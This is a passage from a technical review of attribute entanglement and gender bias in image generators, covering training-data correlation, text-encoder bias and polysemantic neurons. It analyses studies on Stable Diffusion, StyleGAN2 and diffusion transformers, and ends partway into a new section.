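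This limits what the proof by Träuble and colleagues can explain. GANs and diffusion models also start from independent random numbers, so we should expect those inputs to mix correlated traits. But editors usually work deeper in the network, in StyleGAN's second code or at a U-Net's bottleneck. Activations there don't have to be independent, so the network could keep gender and glasses on separate axes and still reproduce the correlation. Whether it does depends on the trained network and can't be determined from the data.

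### Bias beyond the data

If a generator exaggerates the patterns in its training data, the data can't be the whole explanation. Several researchers have reported this effect, called bias amplification, in image generators. Friedrich and colleagues found it in Stable Diffusion in 2023 by comparing generated images with training images that resembled the prompt. The DiffLens paper by Shi and colleagues cites earlier research in which diffusion models that take no prompt exaggerated biases in gender, race and age.

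Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that much of the apparent effect comes from an unfair comparison. They generated images of 62 occupations with four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training images whose captions named the same occupation. If G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images, amplification is

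A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those in the generated images, a gap of 15 points. However, many training captions include the person's gender, especially when it is unusual for the job. Captions for female mechanics included a gender word 68% of the time, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts contained no gender words. Among the engineers in the training images whose captions didn't mention gender either, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images.

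They then made the comparison fairer in several ways, with these average results for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Training images and prompts | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
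| Training captions used as the prompts, without gender words | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 makes the model look a little better than it is. When a caption names the person's gender, the model only has to follow it, and it did so 98% of the time. The figure of 2.05 is more informative because the model had to supply the gender itself.

With both restrictions, amplification was still 8.72 points for prompts beginning "A portrait photo of", although for two of the four prompts it was too small to distinguish from zero. Seshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of the text encoder, which had its own training data. Their result still removes most of the case for amplification in this setting. A generator that fits its training data well has learned how people with a given caption look, so its images of people will vary with the caption.

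The small shifts that Zhang and colleagues found in generators without prompts also support the training-data explanation. However, their measure counts weakened biases as well as strengthened ones, and they didn't measure race. They found larger shifts in a GAN called BigGAN and in a diffusion model with 64 bottleneck channels rather than 256. A narrower network has less room for features, so crowding could explain the diffusion model's larger shifts. But the narrower model also produced worse images, and a poor fit can change how often attributes appear even without shared neurons.

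### Correlation as a cause of shared neurons

Supporters of the shared-neuron explanation can accept most of this and still argue that shared neurons matter. Perhaps correlations in the data determine which features share neurons. The data would then explain why gender is linked to glasses rather than, for example, background colour, and the shared neurons would explain why editing either gender or glasses changes the other.

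The best evidence for this comes from text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of small network that Elhage and colleagues used, but replaced the artificial features with real ones. Each example recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage.

Overlap between features was a disadvantage in the toy models from the previous section, but it could be useful when words were correlated. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" helps the network recover "Christmas". Related words also helped with "Beatles", which the network recovered very poorly when no other word was present but much better in real passages. The surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles".

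A face generator might likewise represent gender and glasses with overlapping directions. The overlap would help it reproduce typical faces, but editing gender would also affect glasses. In that case, the correlation in the training data would have produced the shared neurons.

The amount of overlap also depended on the network. Prieto and colleagues varied the number of hidden values in a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six, the directions formed the same circle. With six to ten, the network paired features at opposite ends of an axis and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12, each feature had its own direction. The correlations were the same every time, so they alone didn't determine whether features overlapped. In the word networks, clusters of related words were clear with 200 hidden values and weaker with 800, but they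 returned when training penalised large weights, because overlapping directions for correlated features need smaller weights.

Correlation can also lead a network to represent two features as opposites. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, features that rarely appear together can share one axis in opposite directions with little interference. Beards and lipstick might be such a pair in a face generator. Adding a beard would then remove lipstick, as we would expect from the training photographs. The survey stresses that the outcome depends on both the correlation and the training objective.

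We should be careful about applying the argument from correlated data to images. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), correlations between inputs shaped how small models arranged their features. In image classifiers, though, the arrangement depended on correlations in the network's own activations at a given layer, not on correlations between classes in the data. Earlier layers may therefore strengthen or weaken a correlation before it affects which features overlap.

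One observation from an image generator suggests that correlation leads features to share neurons. Chen and colleagues report that in StyleGAN2, the channels most important for age overlap heavily with those for eyeglasses. But they rank channels by their effect on a classifier's scores, and a classifier that has learned to treat glasses as a sign of age could produce the same overlap.

### What we should expect if the data is responsible

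There are now three possibilities to compare. Correlated data may be enough on its own, features may share neurons by chance, or correlated features may come to share neurons. They lead to different expectations about a generator:

| Test | Correlated data alone | Neurons shared by chance | Neurons shared because of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from different random weights | The same traits stay linked | Different traits become linked | The same traits stay linked |
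| Retrain on photographs without the correlation | Association and spillover disappear | Much of the spillover remains | Most of the spillover disappears |
| Find the direction from a balanced sample | Spillover disappears | Spillover remains if features interfere | Spillover remains if features interfere |
| Widen the layer, with the same data | Little changes once the generator fits well | Spillover falls | Spillover falls |
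| Edit a trait that is uncorrelated with another in the data | The other trait doesn't change | The other trait sometimes changes | The other trait rarely changes |

If correlated training data alone explains the entanglement, editing one trait should never shift another in the direction opposite to their correlation in the data. Different kinds of generator trained on the same photographs should also link the same traits.

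Retraining from different random weights is less decisive than it first seemed. It can rule out chance as the reason traits share neurons, but if the same traits stay linked, correlated features may still be sharing neurons. Widening the layer is a better way to separate the effect of shared neurons from that of correlated data. The association between traits in ordinary samples should stay as strong as it is in the data, so if spillover falls while the association doesn't change, the data alone can't explain the spillover.

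## The case that text conditioning brings the coupling in

A text-to-image generator usually combines parts trained on different data. The image network learns from captioned pictures, but it receives prompts through a separately trained text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes from CLIP. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the gender bias they measured came from this encoder. If the text-conditioning explanation is right, a good deal of it did. The word "nurse" would already be associated with women when it leaves the encoder, or would pick up that association in the attention layers, and the image network would reproduce it in the picture.

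Researchers who study this explanation mostly ask whether naming a profession changes the shares of men and women in the pictures. This measures output skew for a single prompt, or an association between profession and gender across many prompts. They say much less about whether making a face male also adds glasses.

### How close "nurse" is to "woman nurse"

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) gave an early formal version of the argument in *Bias Begets Bias*. They measure bias in a text encoder by the distance d between the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman nurse". They then use total variation (TV) to compare the distributions of images that the two prompts produce. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one set of images. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

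Suppose that moving the embedding by d changes the image network's output by at most L·d at each moment, and that generation lasts for a time T. The differences accumulate over the run, but only up to a limit:

TV("nurse", "woman nurse") ≤ √T · L · d

If d is no more than ε/(√T · L), the pictures for "nurse" are within a total variation (TV) distance of ε from those for "woman nurse". Kuchlous and colleagues also assume that pictures of female and male nurses hardly overlap, with a TV distance of at least 1 − ε. The pictures for "nurse" must then be at least 1 − 2ε from those for "man nurse". With ε = 0.05, nearly every pictured nurse would look like a woman.

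Kuchlous and colleagues call this degree of closeness "an extremely strong requirement". The same limit applies to "woman nurse" and "man nurse", whose pictures can differ by 1 − ε only if their embeddings are at least (1 − ε)/(√T · L) apart. So the two gendered prompts have to be at least (1 − ε)/ε times as far from each other as "nurse" is from "woman nurse", which is 19 times as far for ε = 0.05. If the target is equal shares of men and women, the theorem needs ε below 0.25, so the ratio must be more than three.

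Ordinary captions are far from meeting this condition. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) made masculine and feminine versions of captions by replacing only the word "person" or "people". For 418 captions from one dataset, the neutral embedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.931 with the masculine version and 0.909 with the feminine one in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For embeddings of unit length, those are distances of about 0.37 and 0.43, so the masculine and feminine versions are at most 0.80 apart, or 2.2 times the shorter distance. These are averages, so the theorem might still cover a few strongly stereotyped words.

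An experiment by Kuchlous and colleagues is better evidence than their theorem. They trained a small diffusion model from scratch on pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with each class balanced between men and women. The embeddings were biased, with "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". The model drew mostly female nurses and mostly male philosophers, while "person" gave a roughly even split. The training pictures can't explain this skew, because they were balanced. The biased embeddings alone can't explain it either, because the three prompts still had different embeddings, so a network that fitted its data perfectly would have drawn equal numbers of men and women for each. The bias presumably mattered because the network treated nearby prompts as similar.

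Wu, Nakashima and Garcia followed the difference between neutral, masculine and feminine prompts through three versions of Stable Diffusion, using the same starting noise for every prompt in a set. They compared the text embeddings, the compressed images at the end of denoising, and the finished pictures. The table's similarities for the pictures were computed with DINO, an image-recognition network.

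| Similarity of neutral to masculine / feminine | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.931 / 0.909 | 0.982 / 0.980 | 0.982 / 0.980 |
| Compressed image | 0.798 / 0.770 | 0.790 / 0.767 | 0.782 / 0.755 |
| Finished picture | 0.576 / 0.543 | 0.581 / 0.545 | 0.566 / 0.527 |

Neutral prompts were closer to masculine ones than to feminine ones at every stage. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding and persists from there. Their figures make this doubtful. Between versions 1.4 and 2.0, the gap in the text embeddings fell from 0.022 to 0.002, but the gap in the pictures rose slightly, from 0.033 to 0.036. The two versions use different text encoders, so the raw similarities may not be comparable, but the relative gap also shrank. The neutral text was about 24% closer to the masculine version in 1.4 and about 10%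 closer in 2.0. Wu and colleagues also never altered an embedding to see whether the pictures changed.

### Changing the text embedding

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, did alter it. Their method, SAE Debias, uses Bias in Bios, a dataset with 257,478 short biographies in its training set, each labelled with one of 28 occupations and a gender inferred from pronouns. It works as follows:

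1. Run each biography through the text encoder and record the vector at the end-of-sentence marker in the second-to-last layer.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. For the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion, it may use only 32 dictionary entries at a time.
3. For each occupation, subtract the average entries for women's biographies from those for men's.
4. When someone enters a prompt, convert this difference back into an ordinary vector and add a small negative multiple of it at the job word.

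For an occupation outside the 28, the method blends the stored directions according to their similarity to the new job word.

Comparing men and women within one occupation keeps the occupation out of the direction. But the biographies still contain names and pronouns, so the direction partly reflects the difference between "he" and "she". Finding this direction confirms that the encoder represents gender, but not that it associates the word "nurse" alone with a gender.

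To test SAE Debias, Wu and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 83 professions, from prompts that didn't specify a gender. Their skew score is the average share of whichever gender was more common. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method lowered the score from 85.18% to 83.49%. With only ten pictures per profession, a generator that chose genders with equal probability would still score about 62%, so the method removed only about 7% of the skew above that level. Two other methods that change the embeddings left the skew at 84.58% and 84.70%. On the larger SDXL model, SAE Debias reduced skew by more than 6%, but a standard score for image quality fell from 13.79 to 10.25.

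The small effect is weak evidence against the explanation, because the edit may have been poor. Wu and colleagues' formula, as written, moves every profession towards the female average, which should reduce the skew for plumbers but worsen it for nurses.

Another method in their comparison, Prompt Debias, projects the text embeddings to reduce gender bias, and it changed the output much more. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the skew rose to 99.76%, and 99.64% of the pictures meant to show a woman showed a man. In version 2.1, it gave the lowest skew of any method, 76.57%, but about 11% of the pictures for gendered prompts showed the wrong gender. Changing the text embeddings can clearly control gender in the picture. But even successfully removing gender from an embedding doesn't guarantee equal numbers of men and women, because the image network still has to draw people who look like one or the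 other.

This explanation doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons either. Wu and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder partly to deal with them. But here the polysemantic neurons would be in the text encoder, so even if they caused the coupling, the image generator's own neurons might not be the cause.

### Splitting "dentist" into two parts

Park, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Negation without Confusion*, offer a more direct way to find gender in a profession's embedding. They work mainly on prompts such as "a bakery without bread", which often produce pictures of bread. To illustrate the problem, they split the embedding of "dentist" into a part that lies along the embedding of "man" and a remainder, which they call style:

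x_bias = [(x_dentist · x_man) / (x_man · x_man)] x_man

x_style = x_dentist − x_bias

They then add the embedding of "woman" to the style part to get a female dentist. They show example pictures but don't count how often the change works.

The projection can produce a male component where none exists, because "man" and "dentist" both refer to people. Imagine embeddings with three coordinates, for being a person, for gender (positive for male) and for dentistry. Let "man" be (1, 1, 0), "woman" (1, −1, 0) and a gender-neutral "dentist" (1, 0, 1). Projecting "dentist" onto "man" gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which looks like a male bias. Projecting it onto "woman" would give an equally large female component. Subtracting the projection onto "man" leaves a style part of (0.5, −0.5, 1), so removing the supposed bias makes the neutral dentist female. Projecting "dentist" onto the difference between "man"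 and "woman" correctly gives zero.

Park and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that general concepts don't split along a single explicit direction. The embedding of "bakery" overlaps with those of cakes, trays and other things that go with bread, so subtracting the embedding of "bread" leaves some of the association with bread. Their full method therefore uses several prompts that imply bread and several that describe a bakery without it, and estimates a direction from each set. Using one direction per set worked better than using more. The difficulty may be more that a single word rarely supplies the right direction than that one direction is too few.

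The method changes only the text embedding and leaves the image network unchanged. An automated question-answering score for how well the images matched the prompts rose from 0.460 to 0.595 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 0.661 to 0.842 in FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer. So some of the link between bakeries and bread passes through the text embedding. The experiments didn't include an equivalent measurement for professions and gender.

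### What attention adds

Even a neutral embedding could lead to a stereotyped picture if the attention layers matched it with the wrong visual features. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia looked for signs of this in the objects around people. They detected the objects in each picture and sorted them by whether the prompt named them and whether they lay where attention to one of the prompt's nouns was high.

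Objects named in the prompt appeared about equally often for men and women in most datasets, but the frequency of unnamed objects differed significantly by gender in every dataset. With captions from Flickr30k and Stable Diffusion 2.0, masculine prompts accounted for 91% of the baseball teams but 31% of the children. Unnamed objects also differed by gender outside the regions linked to a noun. This suggests that the image network adds objects that match the person in the image, as we would expect if it had learned correlations from its training pictures. The evidence isn't conclusive because the attention maps covered only nouns, so other parts of the prompt could have influenced the remaining regions.

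*BiasMap* directly measures how much attention to gender and attention to profession overlap. It produces one attention map for the word "gender" and another for a profession such as "chef", even though the original prompt mentions only the profession. It keeps the 30% of each map with the highest attention, then divides the area these regions share by the total area they cover. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.18 by chance. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 20 occupations and 100 pictures of each, the average score was 0.363.

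If this overlap caused the skew, reducing one should reduce the other. The results for gender don't fit that well:

| Method | Gap between shares of men and women | Overlap of attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| FairDiffusion, which changes the prompts | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| H-Space, which edits the U-Net's bottleneck | 0.09 | 0.312 |
| *BiasMap*'s own method, which separates the maps | 0.48 | 0.215 |

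FairDiffusion removed most of the gender gap while the overlap grew. Separating the maps cut the overlap by 41% but left most of the gender gap, though it reduced the race gap from 0.82 to 0.38. The results for individual professions give little reason to treat the overlap, as *BiasMap* does, as a deeper bias that remains when the output looks fair. Journalists had a high overlap of 0.434 with almost equal numbers of men and women, while mechanics had the lowest overlap, 0.175, and a gap of 0.88. Across all 20 professions, the correlation between overlap and gap is about −0.3, so if anything the professions with more overlap were less skewed.

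The overlap also varies with depth. For five professions, it was 0.42 to 0.48 in the first high-resolution block of the U-Net, 0.15 to 0.19 at the bottleneck, and 0.35 to 0.47 in the last block. At the bottleneck it was therefore no greater than chance. The neurons there could still be polysemantic, because two concepts can activate the same channels in different parts of a picture.

### Layers where gender enters the picture

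Diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 process words and image patches in the same attention layers, so text and picture can influence each other at every step. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied StyleGAN2, looked for the layers that matter most. They generated one picture from a prompt such as "female nurse" and another from "male nurse", using the same starting noise. Then they repeated the first run, but early in generation they replaced the image-patch values at one layer with those from the second run. A layer scored higher the more closely the new picture resembled the second one.

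Chen, Zhang and colleagues call the few layers that stood out "hubs". These were layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, and layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. They infer from the attention patterns that the early hubs lay out the picture, that layer 18 in FLUX.1-dev and layer 3 in Stable Diffusion 3 take in the gender word most strongly, and that the late hubs spread the result across the image. Layer 26 of FLUX.1-dev doesn't fit this pattern, because it had a large effect but little attention activity. They suggest that feed-forward layers produce its effect, which would again make neurons relevant.

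Both prompts name a gender, so this experiment locates only where the word "female" affects the picture. Testing the text-conditioning explanation requires finding where "nurse" alone affects the picture, which could be in other layers.

A second experiment used prompts that named only an occupation. As Stable Diffusion 3 processed them, its internal text features soon became more similar to those for the gender stereotypically linked to the occupation than to those for the other gender. Chen, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a loop in which the emerging picture changes the text features, which then reinforce the picture's bias. When they altered only the image patches, the text features moved towards the other gender, so the picture can influence the text features. The text encoder could also have produced the original pattern if the embedding leaned towards one gender from the start.

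Their debiasing method builds on this by learning one vector per hub and adding it to the image patches early in generation, without changing the text. They tested it on prompts for 100 occupations, with six pictures each. For gender, their fairness score is 1 minus the difference between the shares of men and women.

| Method | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 0.113 |
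| FairImagen, which makes the text embedding more neutral | 0.236 | 0.173 |
| WeakGuidance, which adds a gender to the text embedding | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| FairDiffusion, which adds instructions to the prompt | 0.244 | 0.648 |
| FairFlow, at the hubs | 0.600 | 0.597 |
| FairFlow, at random layers | not tested | 0.430 |

A score of 0.084 means about 96% of the people had the more common gender, and 0.600 means about 70%. On FLUX.1-dev, changing the image side worked better than any change to the text. On Stable Diffusion 3, FairDiffusion did best for gender, but its image quality score fell from 0.749 to 0.484.

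We can't infer from these results where the bias begins. If a biased embedding caused the skew, a later correction could still cancel it, just as a changed prompt could cancel a bias in the image network. The last row also shows that steering random layers achieved about two thirds of the improvement, so much of the effect doesn't depend on steering the hubs.

How the vectors were learned mattered more. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average internal values for one gender from those for the other, fairness on Stable Diffusion 3 was 0.090, slightly worse than with no intervention. Haas and colleagues also found their directions by subtracting averages, but in their face model this did change gender.

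### Generators that take no text

The main objection to the text-conditioning explanation is that face generators without text input show the same problems. Haas and colleagues edited gender in a model that takes no prompt, and the edit changed age almost as much as gender. The P2 face model that Shi and colleagues edited takes no prompt either, and its output is skewed. StyleGAN2, which also takes no text, links age with glasses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues themselves accept that an image network trained on biased data may favour the majority group, whatever the text encoder does.

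Some of this evidence might still depend on text because of how it was measured. Haas and colleagues scored their faces with CLIP, which may itself associate "man" with "old", and Kuchlous and colleagues warn that biased embeddings can distort such scores. But Shen and colleagues found a correlation between gender and glasses using an image classifier, so bias in CLIP can't account for all of the evidence.

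The objection also applies to generators that use prompts. Suppose someone enters "a photo of a doctor" 100 times with different starting noise. The text encoder produces the same embedding every time, yet some of the doctors are men and others are women. The embedding may determine how many are men, but it can't explain why a particular doctor is a man. If the men also wear glasses more often than the women, differences between prompts can't be the cause, because the prompts are identical. Something in the image network has to link the glasses to the men. The same is true of edit spillover when an editor changes the U-Net's bottleneck and keeps the prompt fixed.

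Text can still affect an edit if the editor finds the direction by comparing pictures generated from prompts such as "male doctor" and "female doctor", because any difference in age between the two sets becomes part of the direction.

Text conditioning therefore explains why generated nurses are mostly women better than it explains why a gender edit adds glasses. Researchers could test the prompt's role within one model, because Stable Diffusion can also generate pictures from an empty prompt. If gender and glasses were as strongly linked in those pictures as in pictures of doctors or nurses, the wording of the prompt would contribute little to the link.

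## Are single units in image generators polysemantic?

The shared-neuron explanation depends on image generators having many neurons that each respond to several unrelated concepts. The examples so far, such as the neuron for lipstick and wild boars, come from image classifiers. A classifier can ignore anything in a picture that doesn't affect the label, while a generator has to draw all of it, so the two kinds of network may use their neurons differently. Researchers can also check neurons more directly in a generator, by switching one off and seeing what disappears from the picture.

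### Units for tables, sofas and people

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, did this with GANs trained on photographs of scenes such as kitchens, living rooms and churches. They first gave each unit a label:

1. They generated a set of images and recorded where in each image the unit was active.
2. They kept only the positions where its activity exceeded a threshold.
3. A separate network outlined the objects in the images.
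4. For each kind of object, they divided the area where the object and the active region overlapped by the total area the two covered. The object with the highest score became the unit's label.

One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, even though the tables varied in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. Many matches were looser, because a unit counted as a match if it scored above 0.05 with at least three quarters of the pixels correct. In a living-room generator, almost no units in the first convolutional layer matched objects, many in layers 4 to 7 did, and units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. Adding a normalisation step to the network raised the number of matching units by 19%.

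These labels don't show whether a unit is monosemantic, because the method keeps only the best match. A unit that responded equally to sofas and ceilings would get only one label. Bau and colleagues found a unit much like this when they compared their labels with human ones. People labeled it "sofa" after seeing the 20 images that activated it most. The automatic method labeled it "ceiling" because it was often active on ceilings in a sample of 1,000 images.

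They collected human labels for all 512 units in that layer. For 201 of them, or 39%, at least half of the answers used the same word. The other 311 aren't necessarily polysemantic, because people may describe one texture or shape in different words. Some of the 201 may still be polysemantic, because a unit can respond to other things outside its top images, as the sofa unit did.

Bau and colleagues searched for the set of 20 units that most affected a given kind of object. In a conference-room generator, switching off one set removed most of the people, and switching off others removed most of the curtains or windows. Switching off the sets for tables and chairs shrank those objects but rarely removed them. In a church generator, switching off the units for trees left the buildings in place.

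If the units for trees had been equally important for buildings, the buildings should have degraded too. But this is weak evidence about typical units. The search picked units for their effect on a single object, and the score counted only that object's pixels, so it would miss smaller side effects on everything else.

### Single channels for gender and glasses

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) studied how the channels of StyleGAN2 relate to facial attributes. StyleGAN2 converts its second latent code into one setting per channel, a number that controls how strongly the channel contributes to the picture. The face model has 6,048 of these settings for ordinary channels and another 3,040 that affect only colour. Changing a setting shows what the channel does, although the setting isn't the channel's activation.

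Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces, used classifiers to label them for 31 attributes, and trained models to predict those attributes from the numbers inside the generator. Each score has a maximum of 1.

| Numbers used for prediction | Each number tied to one attribute | Each attribute tied to one number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First latent code | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Second latent code | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
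| Channel settings | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The second code predicts the attributes almost as well as the channel settings do, but its individual coordinates mix attributes more. Wu and colleagues think this is because each coordinate influences a whole layer of channels. Whether StyleGAN2 has polysemantic units therefore depends on which units we look at. Shen and colleagues found their age direction, the one that also added glasses, in the second code of an earlier StyleGAN.

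A score of 0.75 summarises how far the predictors relied on each channel for a single attribute. Channels they barely used hardly count, so the score doesn't mean that 75% of the channels are monosemantic. It also covers only the 31 attributes. A channel that changed both gender and background colour could get a perfect score, because background colour wasn't one of them. On the other hand, the classifiers may have made channels look more mixed than they are. For example, the lipstick classifier could score a man wearing lipstick as if he had none.

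Wu and colleagues also looked for channels that control only one attribute. For each of 26 attributes, they collected 1,000 faces that clearly had it, ranked the channels by how consistently their settings differed from the average, and inspected the effects of the top 30 by eye. They found at least one such channel for 16 of the attributes, including one for gender and four for glasses.

A channel that changes gender and little else shows that not all neurons mix unrelated concepts. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' claim that neurons often do, but gender is one of the attributes their argument is about.

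There was no clean channel for "young", however. There were channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, which all correlate with age, so an edit for age has to change several channels at once. It will add glasses if one of them is a glasses channel. This may also be why Chen and colleagues found that the channels most important for age in StyleGAN2 overlapped with those for glasses.

One channel controlled both black and blond hair, and three controlled both bangs and receding hairlines. Each pair looks like opposite ends of one scale, such as hair from dark to light, so it would be odd to call these channels polysemantic.

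The channel for earrings is a better candidate for polysemanticity. Wu and colleagues include it among their controls but mark it "entangled with gender". Even here, the two traits are related if women wear earrings more often in the training photographs.

The search shows that clean channels exist, but not that they are typical. Across all 16 attributes, it found 33 different control channels, about 0.5% of the 6,048. A second search looked for channels that mostly affect one region, such as the hair or the mouth. In the face model, 31% of channels qualified, compared with 15% in a model of cars and 8% in a model of bedrooms.

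These percentages don't measure how many channels are monosemantic. A channel can affect only the hair and still change both its colour and its shape, while a channel for gender has to affect most of the face. Wu and colleagues also had to judge which local channels did something meaningful. Of the 20 most localised channels in each region, they counted 19 as meaningful for eyebrows but only 6 for ears.

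### Studies that call weights "neurons"

Two methods for text-to-image models are based on "concept neurons" or "skilled neurons", but both terms refer to individual weights. A weight is the strength of one connection between units, and a unit's activation depends on many weights.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, studied the weights that compute keys and values in the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They start with a few photographs of one subject, such as a particular cat, and a made-up name for it. The loss L measures how badly the model reconstructs the photographs when the prompt contains that name, plus a penalty for getting worse at drawing other cats. A weight θ counts as a concept neuron if shrinking it slightly would reduce the loss, which is true when

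θ · ∂L/∂θ > 0

In practice, Liu and colleagues add up this quantity over several steps as the weight shrinks, and select the weight if the total exceeds a threshold. Setting all the selected weights to zero lets the model draw the cat. If they also zero the weights selected for a wooden pot, the model can draw the cat and the pot together. The sets of weights for two subjects overlap little.

Finding separate weights for different concepts doesn't show that the concepts use different activation units. Suppose a unit has four incoming weights, and the method selects the first two for the cat and the last two for the pot. The two sets have no weights in common, but both affect the same unit. The model had presumably never been trained on images of this cat, so the selected weights can't be where it stored the concept. They are connections whose removal brings the model's output closer to the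 photographs.

ConceptPrune, a 2024 method by Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, removes a concept instead of adding one. It scores weights in the feed-forward layers by multiplying the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input. It sets a weight to zero if its score is among the highest for prompts that name the concept and higher than its score for comparable prompts that don't. This is a little closer to evidence about units, because a high score may mean the unit feeding the weight responds to the concept. But that unit could also respond to many other things.

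### Neurons that recur across models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studies activation units in the feed-forward layers of much larger models, including diffusion transformers. It examines which neurons have a counterpart in a separately trained network, and whether those neurons are more monosemantic than the rest.

For images, they generated 50,000 pictures with a diffusion transformer and passed them through a second network trained to represent images, such as DINOv2 or OpenCLIP. For every pair of neurons, one from each network, they calculated how strongly the two neurons' activity was correlated across all positions in the pictures. Two neurons match if each is the other's most strongly correlated partner. Dravid and colleagues call these Rosetta Neurons.

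Larger models had more matched neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. The number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons would have about 3 to 5 times as many matches, and the share would fall by half or more. Matches were scarce in untrained networks and when the researchers shuffled one network's picture positions, so the matching procedure alone doesn't explain them.

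They then used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each neuron was monosemantic, meaning that a single visual feature explained the 20 images in which its average activity was highest. GPT-5.4 saw those images along with maps of where the neuron was active. Across three sizes of one diffusion model family, the proportion judged monosemantic rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among the others. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP showed the same pattern.

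#### Why larger models might have both kinds

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as competition for neurons. They rank features by importance, starting at r = 1, and assume that importance wᵣ falls in proportion to r^−β, where β is greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score sᵣ. To calculate it, they take the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly and divide the variance in its activity due to that feature by the variance due to everything else. The network chooses these scores to maximise

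Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, making a feature cleaner brings less benefit if it is already clean. The solution is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows roughly as N^(1/β), so with β = 2 it doubles when the network has about four times as many neurons:

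| Feature's rank | Isolation with r₀ = 10 | Isolation with r₀ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The larger network isolates important features better and gives a few more features their own neurons. But it also represents more of the less important features, which share the remaining neurons. Neurons dominated by one important feature should recur in other networks, while neurons that mix several features will probably differ between networks.

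This complicates the earlier prediction, from the shared-neuron explanation, that widening a layer should reduce spillover. That prediction assumes the wider network represents the same features. If it also represents new ones, spillover should fall between important attributes but could persist or even grow between less important ones.

Like Scherlis and colleagues' toy network, this suggests that neurons for gender and age in a face generator are fairly monosemantic. However, that toy network treats features as uncorrelated, and correlated features matter most for sensitive attributes. If men wear glasses more often than women in the photographs used to train two networks, both networks may develop a neuron that responds to men and glasses. These neurons would match even though each responds to two traits. A match across networks is therefore better evidence that a neuron reflects the data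 than that it represents one concept.

#### How far to trust the judge

Dravid and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 could identify what randomly chosen OpenCLIP neurons respond to. They showed it the 20 images that most activated a neuron, then had it pick out the next five from a shuffled set that also contained five weakly activating images. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its choices were correct with how many of the five it found, was 0.76, compared with 0.49 for guessing.

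The test shows that the judge picks up real information about neurons, but it doesn't check whether the judge's verdicts are correct. If a neuron responds to both clocks and frogs, a judge that detects both can predict the neuron's next images perfectly, even if it then labels the neuron monosemantic. The test also used no neurons from a diffusion model.

The verdicts also depend on how many images the judge sees. When Dravid and colleagues varied the number from 2 to 50, the proportion of neurons judged monosemantic fell as the number rose, although the gap between matched and unmatched neurons remained. We would expect this if some neurons have a second concept outside their top images, like the sofa unit that also responded to ceilings. The instructions were also lenient, because a neuron could pass if its images shared only a texture or a shape, even one that was hard to name.

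The comparison between matched and unmatched neurons is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. Dravid and colleagues make a similar point and treat their measurements as trends across populations of neurons. They also generated the pictures from ImageNet categories, which are mostly objects and animals, so the study wasn't designed to find neurons for gender, age or race.

### One channel for many animals

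*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) compares individual channels with sparse autoencoder features in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in various artistic styles. Both come from the same attention layer in the second half of the U-Net.

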